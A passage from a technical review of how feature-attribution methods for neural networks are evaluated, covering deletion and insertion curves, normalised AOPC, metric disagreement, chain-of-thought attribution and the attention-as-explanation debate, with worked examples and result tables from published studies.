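*Sign agreement* is the share of units whose attribution has the same sign as the effect. On the three large effects, methods A and B get all three signs right and method C gets two. Across all five non-zero effects, B and C each get four right, although B's error is on an effect of 0.02 and C's is on an effect of −0.20. The measure should therefore count only effects above a minimum size.

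Retrieval metrics test whether a method finds the important units. *Precision at k* is the share of the method's top k units that are also in the reference's top k. When units are ranked by absolute value, all three methods have a perfect precision at 3. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen important unit scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. All three methods also have a perfect AUROC if the evaluator uses absolute values. If the evaluator forgets to, unit 3 ranks last in methods A and B, and their AUROC drops to 0.67. Method C still gets 1 because its scores have lost the sign. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this problem by computing precision and recall separately for positive and negative units.

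Taking sign into account can reverse a comparison of real methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* scored 116 features of the language model GPT-2 Small in two ways: with SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and by each feature's weight in a linear probe for sentiment. To measure the effects, the researchers raised each feature's activation and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

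| | Spearman, absolute values | Spearman, with signs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The SHAP scores here were averages over many sentences, which probably explains much of the reversal. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation in a reference sample. The weight has the same sign in every sentence, but the difference is positive in some and negative in others, so the SHAP values largely cancel when averaged.

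### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests an attribution without comparing it to the effects unit by unit. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, summarises it in one number. If f(x) is the original output and x₍ᵢ₎ is the input with the i highest-scoring units removed,

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎)], with i running from 1 to N.

AOPC is the average drop in output over all the steps, so a high value means the output fell early. Suppose the six effects add up. Method C removes units 1, 2 and 3 first, and the total drop goes from 0.60 to 0.90, then back to 0.70 because unit 3 was holding the output down. Its AOPC is 0.730, against 0.835 for method A and 0.830 for method B. AOPC depends only on the order in which units are removed, so method A's doubling does not lower its score.

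Research on text often calls this score *comprehensiveness*. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of *sufficiency* that removes the lowest-scoring units first, so a small drop is better. Other papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025), instead report the area under the curve, where a lower value is better for deletion.

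An *insertion curve* starts from the empty input and restores the highest-scoring units first, so a large area under it is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which doesn't show whether a method did well on insertion or on deletion. For example, a method with an insertion area of 0.9 and a deletion area of 0.5 scores 0.4, the same as a method with areas of 0.6 and 0.2, although only the first found units that are enough to support the output and only the second found units whose removal destroys it.

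### Matching the metric to the use

Retrieval is the right score for someone looking for components to study further. If a researcher has time to examine only three components by hand, all three methods in the example are equally good, since each selects the same three. Someone who wants to know how far the output will move after an edit needs a low absolute error, so method B is the best choice. Someone who wants to tell units that support the output from units that oppose it needs the correct sign, which rules out method C. Rank correlation is useful when the whole order matters, for instance when an engineer will remove components from the bottom of the list until the model is small enough.

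Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar position. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree with one another about which of two explanations is better. They argue that this happens because an attribution doesn't by itself make a definite claim, not because of measurement error. The same attribution scores can be used to predict changes in the output, to rank features, or to select a few of them, and the metric should test whichever use the user relies on.

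In the main case, credit, a US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. The notice names a few factors without numbers, so an error in the size of a score matters only if it changes which factors appear. The sign does matter, since a factor that helped the applicant can't be a reason for the refusal. Signed retrieval therefore seems the natural choice, though the rules don't specify how to measure each factor's effect. For language models, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that the test must re-score the same output quantity that the attribution is about.

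Some kinds of unit have their own scores. For training examples, the usual choice is the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation over retrained models that is limited by the randomness of training. For circuits, which are sets of components thought to carry out a task together, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found misrankings under all three scores it compared.

### Outputs and effects near zero

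Evaluators often divide an effect by the original output to average over inputs. If removing a unit lowers a logit from 2.0 to 1.9, the drop is 5 percent. But when the original logit is close to zero, the same drop of 0.1 gives an extreme percentage, such as 1,000 percent for a logit of 0.01 or −1,000 percent for a logit of −0.01.

One such input can distort an average. If the drop is 5 percent on 99 inputs and 1,000 percent on the hundredth, the mean is about 15 percent. If the drop on the hundredth is −1,000 percent, the mean is about −5 percent, and the unit appears to oppose an output that it supports on every input. Averaging the raw drops avoids this problem. Dividing the total drop by the total output also avoids it, as long as positive and negative outputs don't cancel in the total, and gives 5.05 percent in the first case. The retention measure of Basu and Chakraborty has the same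 weakness when the model's score for the full input is close to its score for the empty one.

Effects near zero cause a different problem, because a rank correlation gives the order of negligible units as much weight as the order of important ones. Method B lost 0.17 of its Spearman correlation because of differences of at most 0.02. With more units, a method can lose nearly all of its correlation this way. Suppose 3 units out of 100 have large positive effects and the other 97 differ only by numerical noise. A method that gets the 3 exactly right and orders the rest at random will average a Spearman correlation of about 0.09 and appear to have failed.

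Units with an effect of exactly zero can also make a method look better than it is. The SHAP study compared scores computed for a single sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. For each of 100 sentences, it used the features that either version ranked highly. Many of the features with high average scores were inactive in the sentence, so ablating them had no effect.

| Features included (neural-network probe) | Scores for this sentence | Averaged scores |
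|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Only those active in the sentence | 0.077 | 0.371 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations of absolute values. With all candidates included, the sentence's own scores did better in all 100 sentences, but among active features they did better in only 27. Their advantage came from separating active features from inactive ones, which anyone can do from the activations without an attribution method.

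An evaluator can estimate the noise level by repeating the measurement, for example with different random replacement values, and then compute the rank correlation only over units whose effects exceed that level. The evaluator should set this threshold before looking at the attributions, so that it can't be chosen to favour one of them. This rank correlation misses the mistake of giving a large score to an excluded unit that has no effect, so the evaluator should also compute absolute error over all units, which will catch it.

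### Curves from different models

Edin and colleagues demonstrate another problem with AOPC using four small models. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The lowest and highest possible AOPC follow from the weights for the two linear models, and the researchers found them for the other two by trying every removal order.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
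| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the two linear models, the weights are perfect attributions, yet they score 0.75 on one model and 0.90 on the other. The second score is higher only because that model depends more heavily on a single input, so its output falls sooner. Comparing scores between the AND model and the OR model is meaningless, because the worst possible order for the first scores higher than the best possible order for the second.

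The highest attainable AOPC also varies widely between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw AOPC across models.

Their remedy is to place each score within its attainable range:

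normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying every order is impossible for long texts, since even ten tokens have 3.6 million possible orders. A *beam search* builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on four of the five data sets, but news articles needed 1,000. The researchers suspect that the models for news articles respond only when several words are removed together, though they didn't test this.

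Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods within a model. On the news articles, the Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between two orders) between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Someone who compares methods on a single model can therefore usually skip the search. Normalising also brings back the danger of a small denominator. If every order gives nearly the same AOPC for an input, the denominator is close to zero, and a trivial difference can move the score from 0 to 1.

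### When the metrics disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how far common metrics agree about the same attributions. They trained one convolutional network to 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed attributions for all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. The metrics were AOPC with up to 100 pixels removed, either highest-scoring or lowest-scoring first, and the Pearson correlation between pixel scores and the effects of changing single pixels.

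Gradient times input ranked best when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and replaced by the average colour, but last when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. The edge detector was one of the two best methods in that second test, but it ranked last on the Pearson measure, where every method's average was close to zero.

The researchers found two causes for the reversal. One is that an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of plain colour, where painting over a few pixels removes little that the network needs. The other is that gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores. Those pixels are removed first, which should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99 percent confident on 59 percent of the images, so the probability had almost no room to rise on them. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80 percent, both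 methods did better than a random order, as they should. Measuring the logit, which has no upper limit, might have prevented part of the problem.

The rankings also varied between images. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking of methods is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and values under 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The method with the best average could easily be a poor choice for the next image. These results come from one small network, and the researchers present them as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

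Metrics can also disagree about attributions for text classifiers. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four attributions for the sentiment of a review that praises a cop story. The attribution from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top words one must delete before the prediction flips.

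To find out which metric to trust, Chan and colleagues paired real attributions with random scores and counted how often each metric gave the real one the better score. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and data set. For BERT, comprehensiveness gave the real attribution the better score in 77 percent of pairs and sufficiency in 74 percent. The figure was 8 percent for a metric that checks only whether deleting the top word flips the prediction. This makes the metric look worse than it is, because deleting one word usually doesn't change the prediction, whichever attribution chose the word, and the resulting ties count as failures.

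A more serious weakness is that the test assumes a real attribution is nearly always more faithful than random scores, which is one of the things the metrics are meant to check.

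## Is an intervention just another attribution method?

A deletion test on a single token removes that token, reruns the model and records how far the output falls. *Leave-one-out*, a basic attribution method, follows the same steps and uses the drop as the token's score. Ju and colleagues conclude that a deletion test treats one attribution method as the truth and measures how closely other methods resemble it, rather than how faithful they are. In their view, removing several tokens at once doesn't change this, because the test then gives an attribution score to a group of tokens.

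If an intervention is just another attribution method, then a test that compares attribution scores with the intervention's effects should rank the method most similar to the intervention first, and changing the intervention should change which method ranks first.

### One model, three winners

Ju and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 data set), with 86.4 percent accuracy. They compared three attribution methods:

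- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output.
- Marg replaces the word with other words that BERT considers likely in its place, and averages the output over them according to their likelihood.
- HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing all the other words with padding, a filler token without content, and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the two classes.

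The first four tests either deleted the highest-scoring fifth of the words in each sentence or replaced them with words sampled from BERT's predictions. The researchers summarised the results with AOPC and with the area under the curve (AUC) of the remaining probability.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
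| Delete top words, AUC (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace top words, AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pad unimportant words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pad unimportant words, AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

An evaluator can make leave-one-out, Marg or HEDGE score best by choosing the test. Leave-one-out scored best on both tests that deleted words, and Marg scored best on both tests that replaced them. HEDGE came last on all four, so Ju and colleagues designed a test to suit it, in which they replaced low-scoring words with padding. HEDGE then scored best on both measures.

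HEDGE's win is the weakest part of this evidence, because the padding test used a different filler and also altered the unimportant words instead of the important ones. HEDGE may have won because of the padding, or because it measures how well a stretch of text supports the prediction by itself. A test that padded the important words would have separated these explanations. The AOPC figures in that row presumably give the probability that remained. They can't be drops in probability, since a drop of 0.978 from altering unimportant words would be a terrible result.

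The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is easier to interpret, because only the replacement rule changed. Marg leads by just 0.013 on AOPC, with no error estimate, but its lead on AUC is larger.

Ju and colleagues go further than the experiment supports when they infer that perturbation tests should not be used for quantitative comparisons at all. They reason that nobody can show that one way of modifying the input is the faithful one. But leave-one-out may well be better at predicting what happens when words are deleted, and Marg at predicting what happens when they are replaced. Once someone specifies the intervention, it may be possible to say which method is best.

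The charge is strongest when a method's design guarantees it a good score. Sarpong and Commey give the example of *completeness*, the requirement that attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Some evaluators use it as a metric, but methods built to satisfy it pass trivially. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the metric Robustness-S_r, which is based on the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. The researchers who introduced the metric also introduced GreedyAS, an attribution method that optimises it, so using the metric to compare GreedyAS with other methods is biased in GreedyAS's favour.

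### Optimising the metric directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, accept that tests favour some methods but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They suggest that if a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, we could search for the explanation that scores highest. They say that an explanation *solves* a metric for an input if no other explanation scores higher.

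One common metric is the rank correlation between a method's attribution scores and the effects of deleting each word alone. Leave-one-out always has a correlation of 1 because its attribution scores are those deletion effects.

Zhou and Shah also claim that leave-one-out solves the metric that measures whether deleting the top word flips the prediction. This is true with two classes but can fail with three. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Deleting one word changes them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and deleting another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher because deleting it causes the larger drop in the predicted class's probability, but only deleting the second word flips the prediction.

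Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve. Zhou and Shah's comprehensiveness is essentially AOPC, computed over the whole sentence. Their sufficiency is the drop in probability when the model sees only the top l words, averaged over l from 0 to the full sentence length. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so they maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

Only the order of the words matters to this difference, but the sentences average 19 words, so there are too many orders to try them all. Each term in the averages depends only on which words are in the top l, so a partial order already has a partial score. Zhou and Shah therefore use a beam search that keeps the 100 best partial orders at each step. Edin and colleagues also used a beam search to find the range of AOPC.

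The final scores are ranks, shifted by a constant so that their signs agree as often as possible with those from leave-one-out. They don't say how much more important one word is than the next. On a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the search gave these results:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
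| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search is also fast. Keeping only the best partial order took 0.38 seconds per sentence and reached a difference of 0.697, still well above LIME, which took 4.75 seconds. Leave-one-out did worse than LIME and SHAP here, even though it deletes words, as all the tests did. So using the same intervention as the test doesn't guarantee a better score when the test removes words in groups and the method removes them one at a time.

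A search should do well on the metric it optimises, but it may do so by exploiting quirks of the metric or the model. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. The search's explanations required deleting the smallest share of words to flip the prediction, 25.2 percent against 28.1 percent for LIME. Their rank correlation with single deletions was 0.438, below 0.527 for LIME and 1 for leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the ranks, in case the explanations depended on a precise ranking that happened to exploit a quirk of the model. The search's advantage shrank a little faster than those of other methods, but it still had the best comprehensiveness when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

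These checks are reassuring but not very independent, since each again deletes words from the same model's input. Zhou and Shah therefore ran another test in which they randomised the labels and inserted text that revealed the new label, so that a model could only succeed by using the inserted text. No search can optimise this test, because the attribution method has no access to which words were inserted. When they inserted single words, the search, LIME and leave-one-out all found every one. When they inserted whole sentences into the positive examples only, the search did best, with 92 percent of its top words correct. But when they inserted sentences into both classes, the search fell to 67 percent, behind LIME and leave-one-out at 72.

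Their explanation is that deleting the inserted sentence makes a positive example look like a negative one only in the first case. In the second, a negative example would contain a different inserted sentence. The search optimises the effect of deletion, which in the second case doesn't produce the comparison that would reveal the mechanism.

Zhou and Shah describe a *duality* between definition and evaluation. Any metric defines an explanation, the one that scores best on it, and any explanation method defines a metric, closeness to that method's scores. The second half weakens the case for deletion tests as much as it helps, because even an arbitrary method defines a metric. Someone could score each word by its length and then judge other methods by how closely they match those scores. The word-length method would win, but the result would be worthless. Deletion tests therefore need a justification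 other than the duality, which applies equally to word length.

### Predicting an effect and explaining the reasoning

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates two claims that someone might make for an attribution:

- This score predicts the effect of deletion.
- This score shows how the model reasons.

For the first claim, deletion is the right reference. Meteorologists check a rainfall forecast against a rain gauge because the gauge measures the rain that fell. Similarly, leave-one-out measures the effects of single deletions, while a gradient estimates them with less computation. Another method's correlation with these effects can be informative, but leave-one-out's perfect correlation is not evidence that it is a good estimate, because it is being compared with itself.

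Ju and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, so their objection concerns the second claim, and for that claim it is correct. Suppose two programs compute x₁ OR x₂. One checks x₁ first and reads x₂ only if x₁ is 0. The other does the same starting with x₂. At (1, 1), each program reads only the input it checks first, so a description of how it reached the answer should credit x₁ for the first program and x₂ for the second. But the programs give the same output for every input, so any deletion test, even one that removes every combination of inputs, will give identical results for both.

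The eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues analyse all share this limit, because the only information they take from the model is its output on the original and altered inputs.

Deletion can also change how a model reasons. Ju and colleagues describe a model, based on work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, that first detects whether a word is missing. It then uses one classifier for intact sentences and an unrelated one for sentences with a missing word. The measured effects of deletion on this model are real and repeatable, but they don't show how it handles intact sentences. Few people would build such a model except to attack attribution methods. Self-repair in ordinary networks is a milder case of the same problem, since a component that was idle in the original run takes over the deleted component's function.

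*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that this can happen when someone optimises a metric on image classifiers. Its method searches for nested masks, keeping between 10 and 90 percent of the image, that give the classifier the highest score for its original class. On ImageNet, the area under the insertion curve was 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods. By the logic of solvability, the optimised maps would be the better explanations.

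Zhang and McMillan tested whether the classifiers were still using the same features. Each channel in a late layer detects some pattern across the image. The researchers switched off these channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the original prediction, until that probability had fallen by half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. On VGG-16, eight established methods kept 36 to 42 percent of their insertion score, and the optimised maps kept 79 percent. Switching off an equal number of random channels barely changed any method's score. Most of the optimised maps' success therefore didn't depend on the channels that had mattered most for the original image.

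They also ran the optimisation on a completely black image, and VGG-16 still named the requested class 94.7 percent of the time. The evidence for that class can't have come from the image, so the masks must have created it.

The channel test is itself an intervention, and Ju and colleagues could raise the same objection to it. Setting channels to zero may put the network in an unnatural state. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that their ratio has no threshold above which an explanation is wrong. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masked image patches gave 45 percent for the optimised maps and 46 to 47 percent for two established methods, so it failed to separate them. The black image still revealed the problem on that model, where the requested class appeared 99.5 percent of the time.

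This limits how far Zhou and Shah's reassuring results generalise. Their search could only keep or delete whole words in short sentences, and it optimised for both deletion and insertion. Zhang and McMillan's search could blend thousands of pixels by varying amounts, and it optimised only for insertion. Its deletion scores on ImageNet were worse than those of every other method they compared.

### Attribution within a chain of thought

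The distinction matters for language models that write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, which scores how much each earlier unit of text contributed to each later one. The units are parts of the question, steps of the reasoning and parts of the answer. AttriCoT removes a unit, keeps the later text fixed, and computes how the probability of that later text changes. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier unit, if present, adds its score to the log probability of the later text.

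In the default version, which removes one unit at a time, the linear model adds nothing. Let S₀ be the log probability of a later step given the full text, and S_i its log probability with unit i removed. Write β_i for the unit's score and γ for the constant in the linear model. The fit then has to satisfy

γ + Σ β_j = S₀

γ + Σ β_j − β_i = S_i

Subtracting gives β_i = S₀ − S_i. Regularisation would have pulled the scores towards zero, but the researchers used none in these experiments, so default AttriCoT is exactly leave-one-out.

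Wei and colleagues evaluate a method by ranking the earlier units by their scores, removing the top one, then the top two, and so on up to 20 percent of them, and measuring the drop in the log probability of the later step each time. The method's score is the area under the curve of these drops, and larger is better. The test removes units the same way AttriCoT does and measures the same output. No other method can beat AttriCoT at the first removal, because AttriCoT's top unit is by definition the one whose removal lowers the log probability most.

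The other methods have less in common with the test. *Thought Anchors* removes the same units but measures the change in the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, not only for the tokens the model wrote. In the prompting method, a language model lists the most important earlier units. A fourth approach blocks attention to a unit in a single layer and estimates the effect with a small network. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for two of the four reasoning models tested. DS-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

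| Method | Uses the test's removal? | DS-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | Yes, with the same output | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with added pairs | Yes, with the same output | 232.4 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors, no logarithm | Yes, with a different output | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Thought Anchors, logarithm | Yes, with a different output | 183.3 | 98.5 |
| Prompting, best result | No, but the prompt included an AttriCoT example | 135.8 | 72.1 |
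| Attention | No | 107.1 | 58.3 |
| Attention, trained | No, but trained on AttriCoT's log probabilities | 101.4 | 56.0 |

Every method that uses the same removal as the test did better than every method that doesn't. The order is what Ju and colleagues would predict, with the method that most closely matches the test in first place. But similarity to the test can't be the whole explanation. For Qwen3-8B, taking a logarithm before averaging the changes in probability made Thought Anchors 63 points worse, far more than the 5-point gap between its better version and AttriCoT. Training the attention method on AttriCoT's log probabilities also made it slightly worse on both of these models.

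AttriCoT beat the better version of Thought Anchors in 19 of 20 comparisons across the four models and five data sets. On GSM8K, it led by 3 to 19 percent. Some of its wins were very narrow, and so was its one loss, on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B (291.7 against 292.4, with standard errors of about 3).

The results are useful evidence for the first claim, because they show that the effects of removing single units are a good guide to which groups of units will have a large effect. This wasn't guaranteed, because chains of thought can repeat themselves, and leave-one-out gives a low score to a fact that appears twice. The version with added pairs could have caught some of this redundancy, but it raised the GSM8K scores by less than 1 percent. That is only weak evidence that redundancy is rare, because the method samples only about 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a chain with 100 units, and its linear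 model has no term for two units that replace each other. Nobody computed the highest attainable score, so it isn't clear how much better a direct search like Zhou and Shah's would do.

The low scores for prompting likewise show only that a language model's list of important steps is a poor guide to what happens when those steps are removed. The list could still be right about which steps the argument depends on. If a chain states twice that a train travels 60 miles, a reader would call that fact essential to the answer, although deleting just one of the statements might change nothing.

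Wei and colleagues mostly keep to the first claim. They describe AttriCoT as more faithful to the model's behaviour, and say in an appendix that they don't address whether the written steps represent the model's hidden computations. They turn to the second claim when they interpret the scores. Parts of the question score high for the first steps, lower for the next ones, and higher again in the second half of the chain. They read the later rise as the model returning to the question to check its answer, and say they plan to test this interpretation.

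If a late step depends on the question, the removal test can't show why. The model may be checking its answer, or the step may only repeat the question's wording, which is easier to predict when the question is still there. The test also holds the later text fixed, so it measures how surprising that text becomes after a removal, not what the model would write instead. Letting the model rewrite the rest of the chain after a removal would show whether it reaches a different answer or works out the missing step for itself, though this takes much more compute. Even this would only show what the model does without the step. Finding out what it was computing when the step was there would still require evidence from its internal activations.

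## What goes wrong when another method or a stand-in model supplies the truth?

The effect of deleting a word is a fact about the model, though a narrow one. Some evaluations use a weaker reference, either the scores of an older or more compute-intensive method or effects measured on a different model from the one used to compute the attributions. The attributions can then agree with the reference because both contain the same error, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

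### The attention debate

In 2019 many text classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each position. An *attention layer* on top gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier predicts from the weighted average of the vectors. Researchers often coloured the words by their weights and presented the result as an explanation.

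Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's rank correlation τ. They repeated the gradient comparison on a simpler model in which each vector depends on a single word. The table gives the average τ for one of the two classes in each data set. The averages for the other class differed by less than 0.1.

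| Texts | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes on anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network is the cause. It mixes information about the surrounding words into the vector at each position, so a weight on a position doesn't apply only to the word there.

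The second column shows that attention weights poorly predict the effect of deleting a single word. The comparison with gradients shows less, because Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient from passing through the attention layer. Their gradient measures how the output responds to a word while the attention weights stay fixed, so it misses any influence the word has by drawing attention away from other words.

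"Attention is not Explanation" states that neither gradients nor leave-one-out should count as ground truth, and that irrelevant words may lower τ by adding noise. In response to the concern about noise, it points out that gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered both figures. But the higher figure doesn't show that gradients and leave-one-out are right about the model's reasoning. Both measure how the output responds to a change in one word, so they would tend to agree for that reason alone.

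Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They searched for other weights and found a set that emphasised "was" instead but left the output at the same 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts and argued that nobody can say the model reached its prediction because it attended to "waste".

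Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed this second experiment. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any one model would produce them all. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902). Its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41, where the maximum is 0.69. A model can therefore make the same predictions with very different attention, although the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search.

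The simplest check was to give every word the same attention weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, but on hospital notes about diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Shuffling the weights of a model like the news classifier without changing its predictions is little evidence about attention in general, because the model classifies almost as well without learned weights.

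In another check, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the recurrent model and imposed them on a stand-in, a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the stand-in reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. They conclude that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words and that the alternatives are not equally good.

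This test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. Inside a recurrent network, the vector for "was" can contain information about "waste" a few words away. Weights that emphasise "was" could correctly describe where that network gets its information but be useless to a network that receives only "was". The result supports the claim that the original weights pick out informative words, but it can't show whether the alternative weights misdescribe the models that produced them.

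### Agreement as a test of quality

Other researchers later cited higher agreement with established methods as a sign that their own attention scores were more faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined that practice in *Order in the Court*, using attention and five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, building on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The team scored 500 texts from each of five data sets, using a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer.

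| Average Kendall's τ | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five other methods | 0.428 | 0.109 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.181 | 0.166 |

On the recurrent network, attention is the outlier, so anyone who judges methods by agreement would reject it. On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods better than they agree with one another, so the same reasoning would make it the most trustworthy of the six. The experiment supports neither conclusion. Neely and colleagues conclude that without an external reference, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. Ju and colleagues make the same complaint about deletion tests.

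The averages leave out each method's comparison with its own SHAP variant, because the similarity of the algorithms biases it. The size of that bias is easiest to see on film-review sentences with DistilBERT:

| Method | Agreement with Grad-SHAP | Agreement with Deep-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.038 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.052 | 0.451 |

An evaluator who took Grad-SHAP as the truth would rate integrated gradients far above DeepLIFT, and one who took Deep-SHAP would conclude the opposite, even though both references are meant to approximate Shapley values. Leaving out the pairings of Grad-SHAP with integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT removes the most obvious bias but not every shared assumption. For example, the researchers used the padding token wherever a method needed a baseline, so an error caused by that choice could appear in several methods.

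*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up, advises practitioners to try several methods and have people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This replaces one weak reference with another, because human intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### Explainers that imitate an expensive method

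Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model many times, so some researchers train a second network, an *explainer*, to approximate them in a single pass. They usually check the explainer's output on unseen inputs against values computed more slowly.

This check measures approximation error, which is the right quantity for deciding whether the fast explainer can replace the slow calculation. It does not measure accuracy against any other target. For the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, both Shapley values are 0.5, but deleting either input lowers the output by 1. An explainer that returns 0.49 and 0.51 is within 0.01 of the Shapley values but underestimates the effect of each deletion by about half. Further training can't fix this, because the exact Shapley values have the same problem. Similarly, if researchers redefine the target to match the output of influence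 functions, which estimate the effect of training examples, good agreement no longer shows that influence functions predict the effect of leaving an example out.

The labels may also contain random errors, because slow calculations usually sample only some of the possible orders in which to add the features. A network trained on many such labels can average out these errors and end up closer to the exact values than its labels are. Even a perfect explainer will appear to have an average squared error equal to the variance of the labels' errors when it is scored against them.

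Systematic errors don't average out. If the calculation represents missing pixels as black, its attributions for black cats will be wrong in both the training and test images. The explainer will learn this error and score better on the test by reproducing it.

### Models trained to report their own internals

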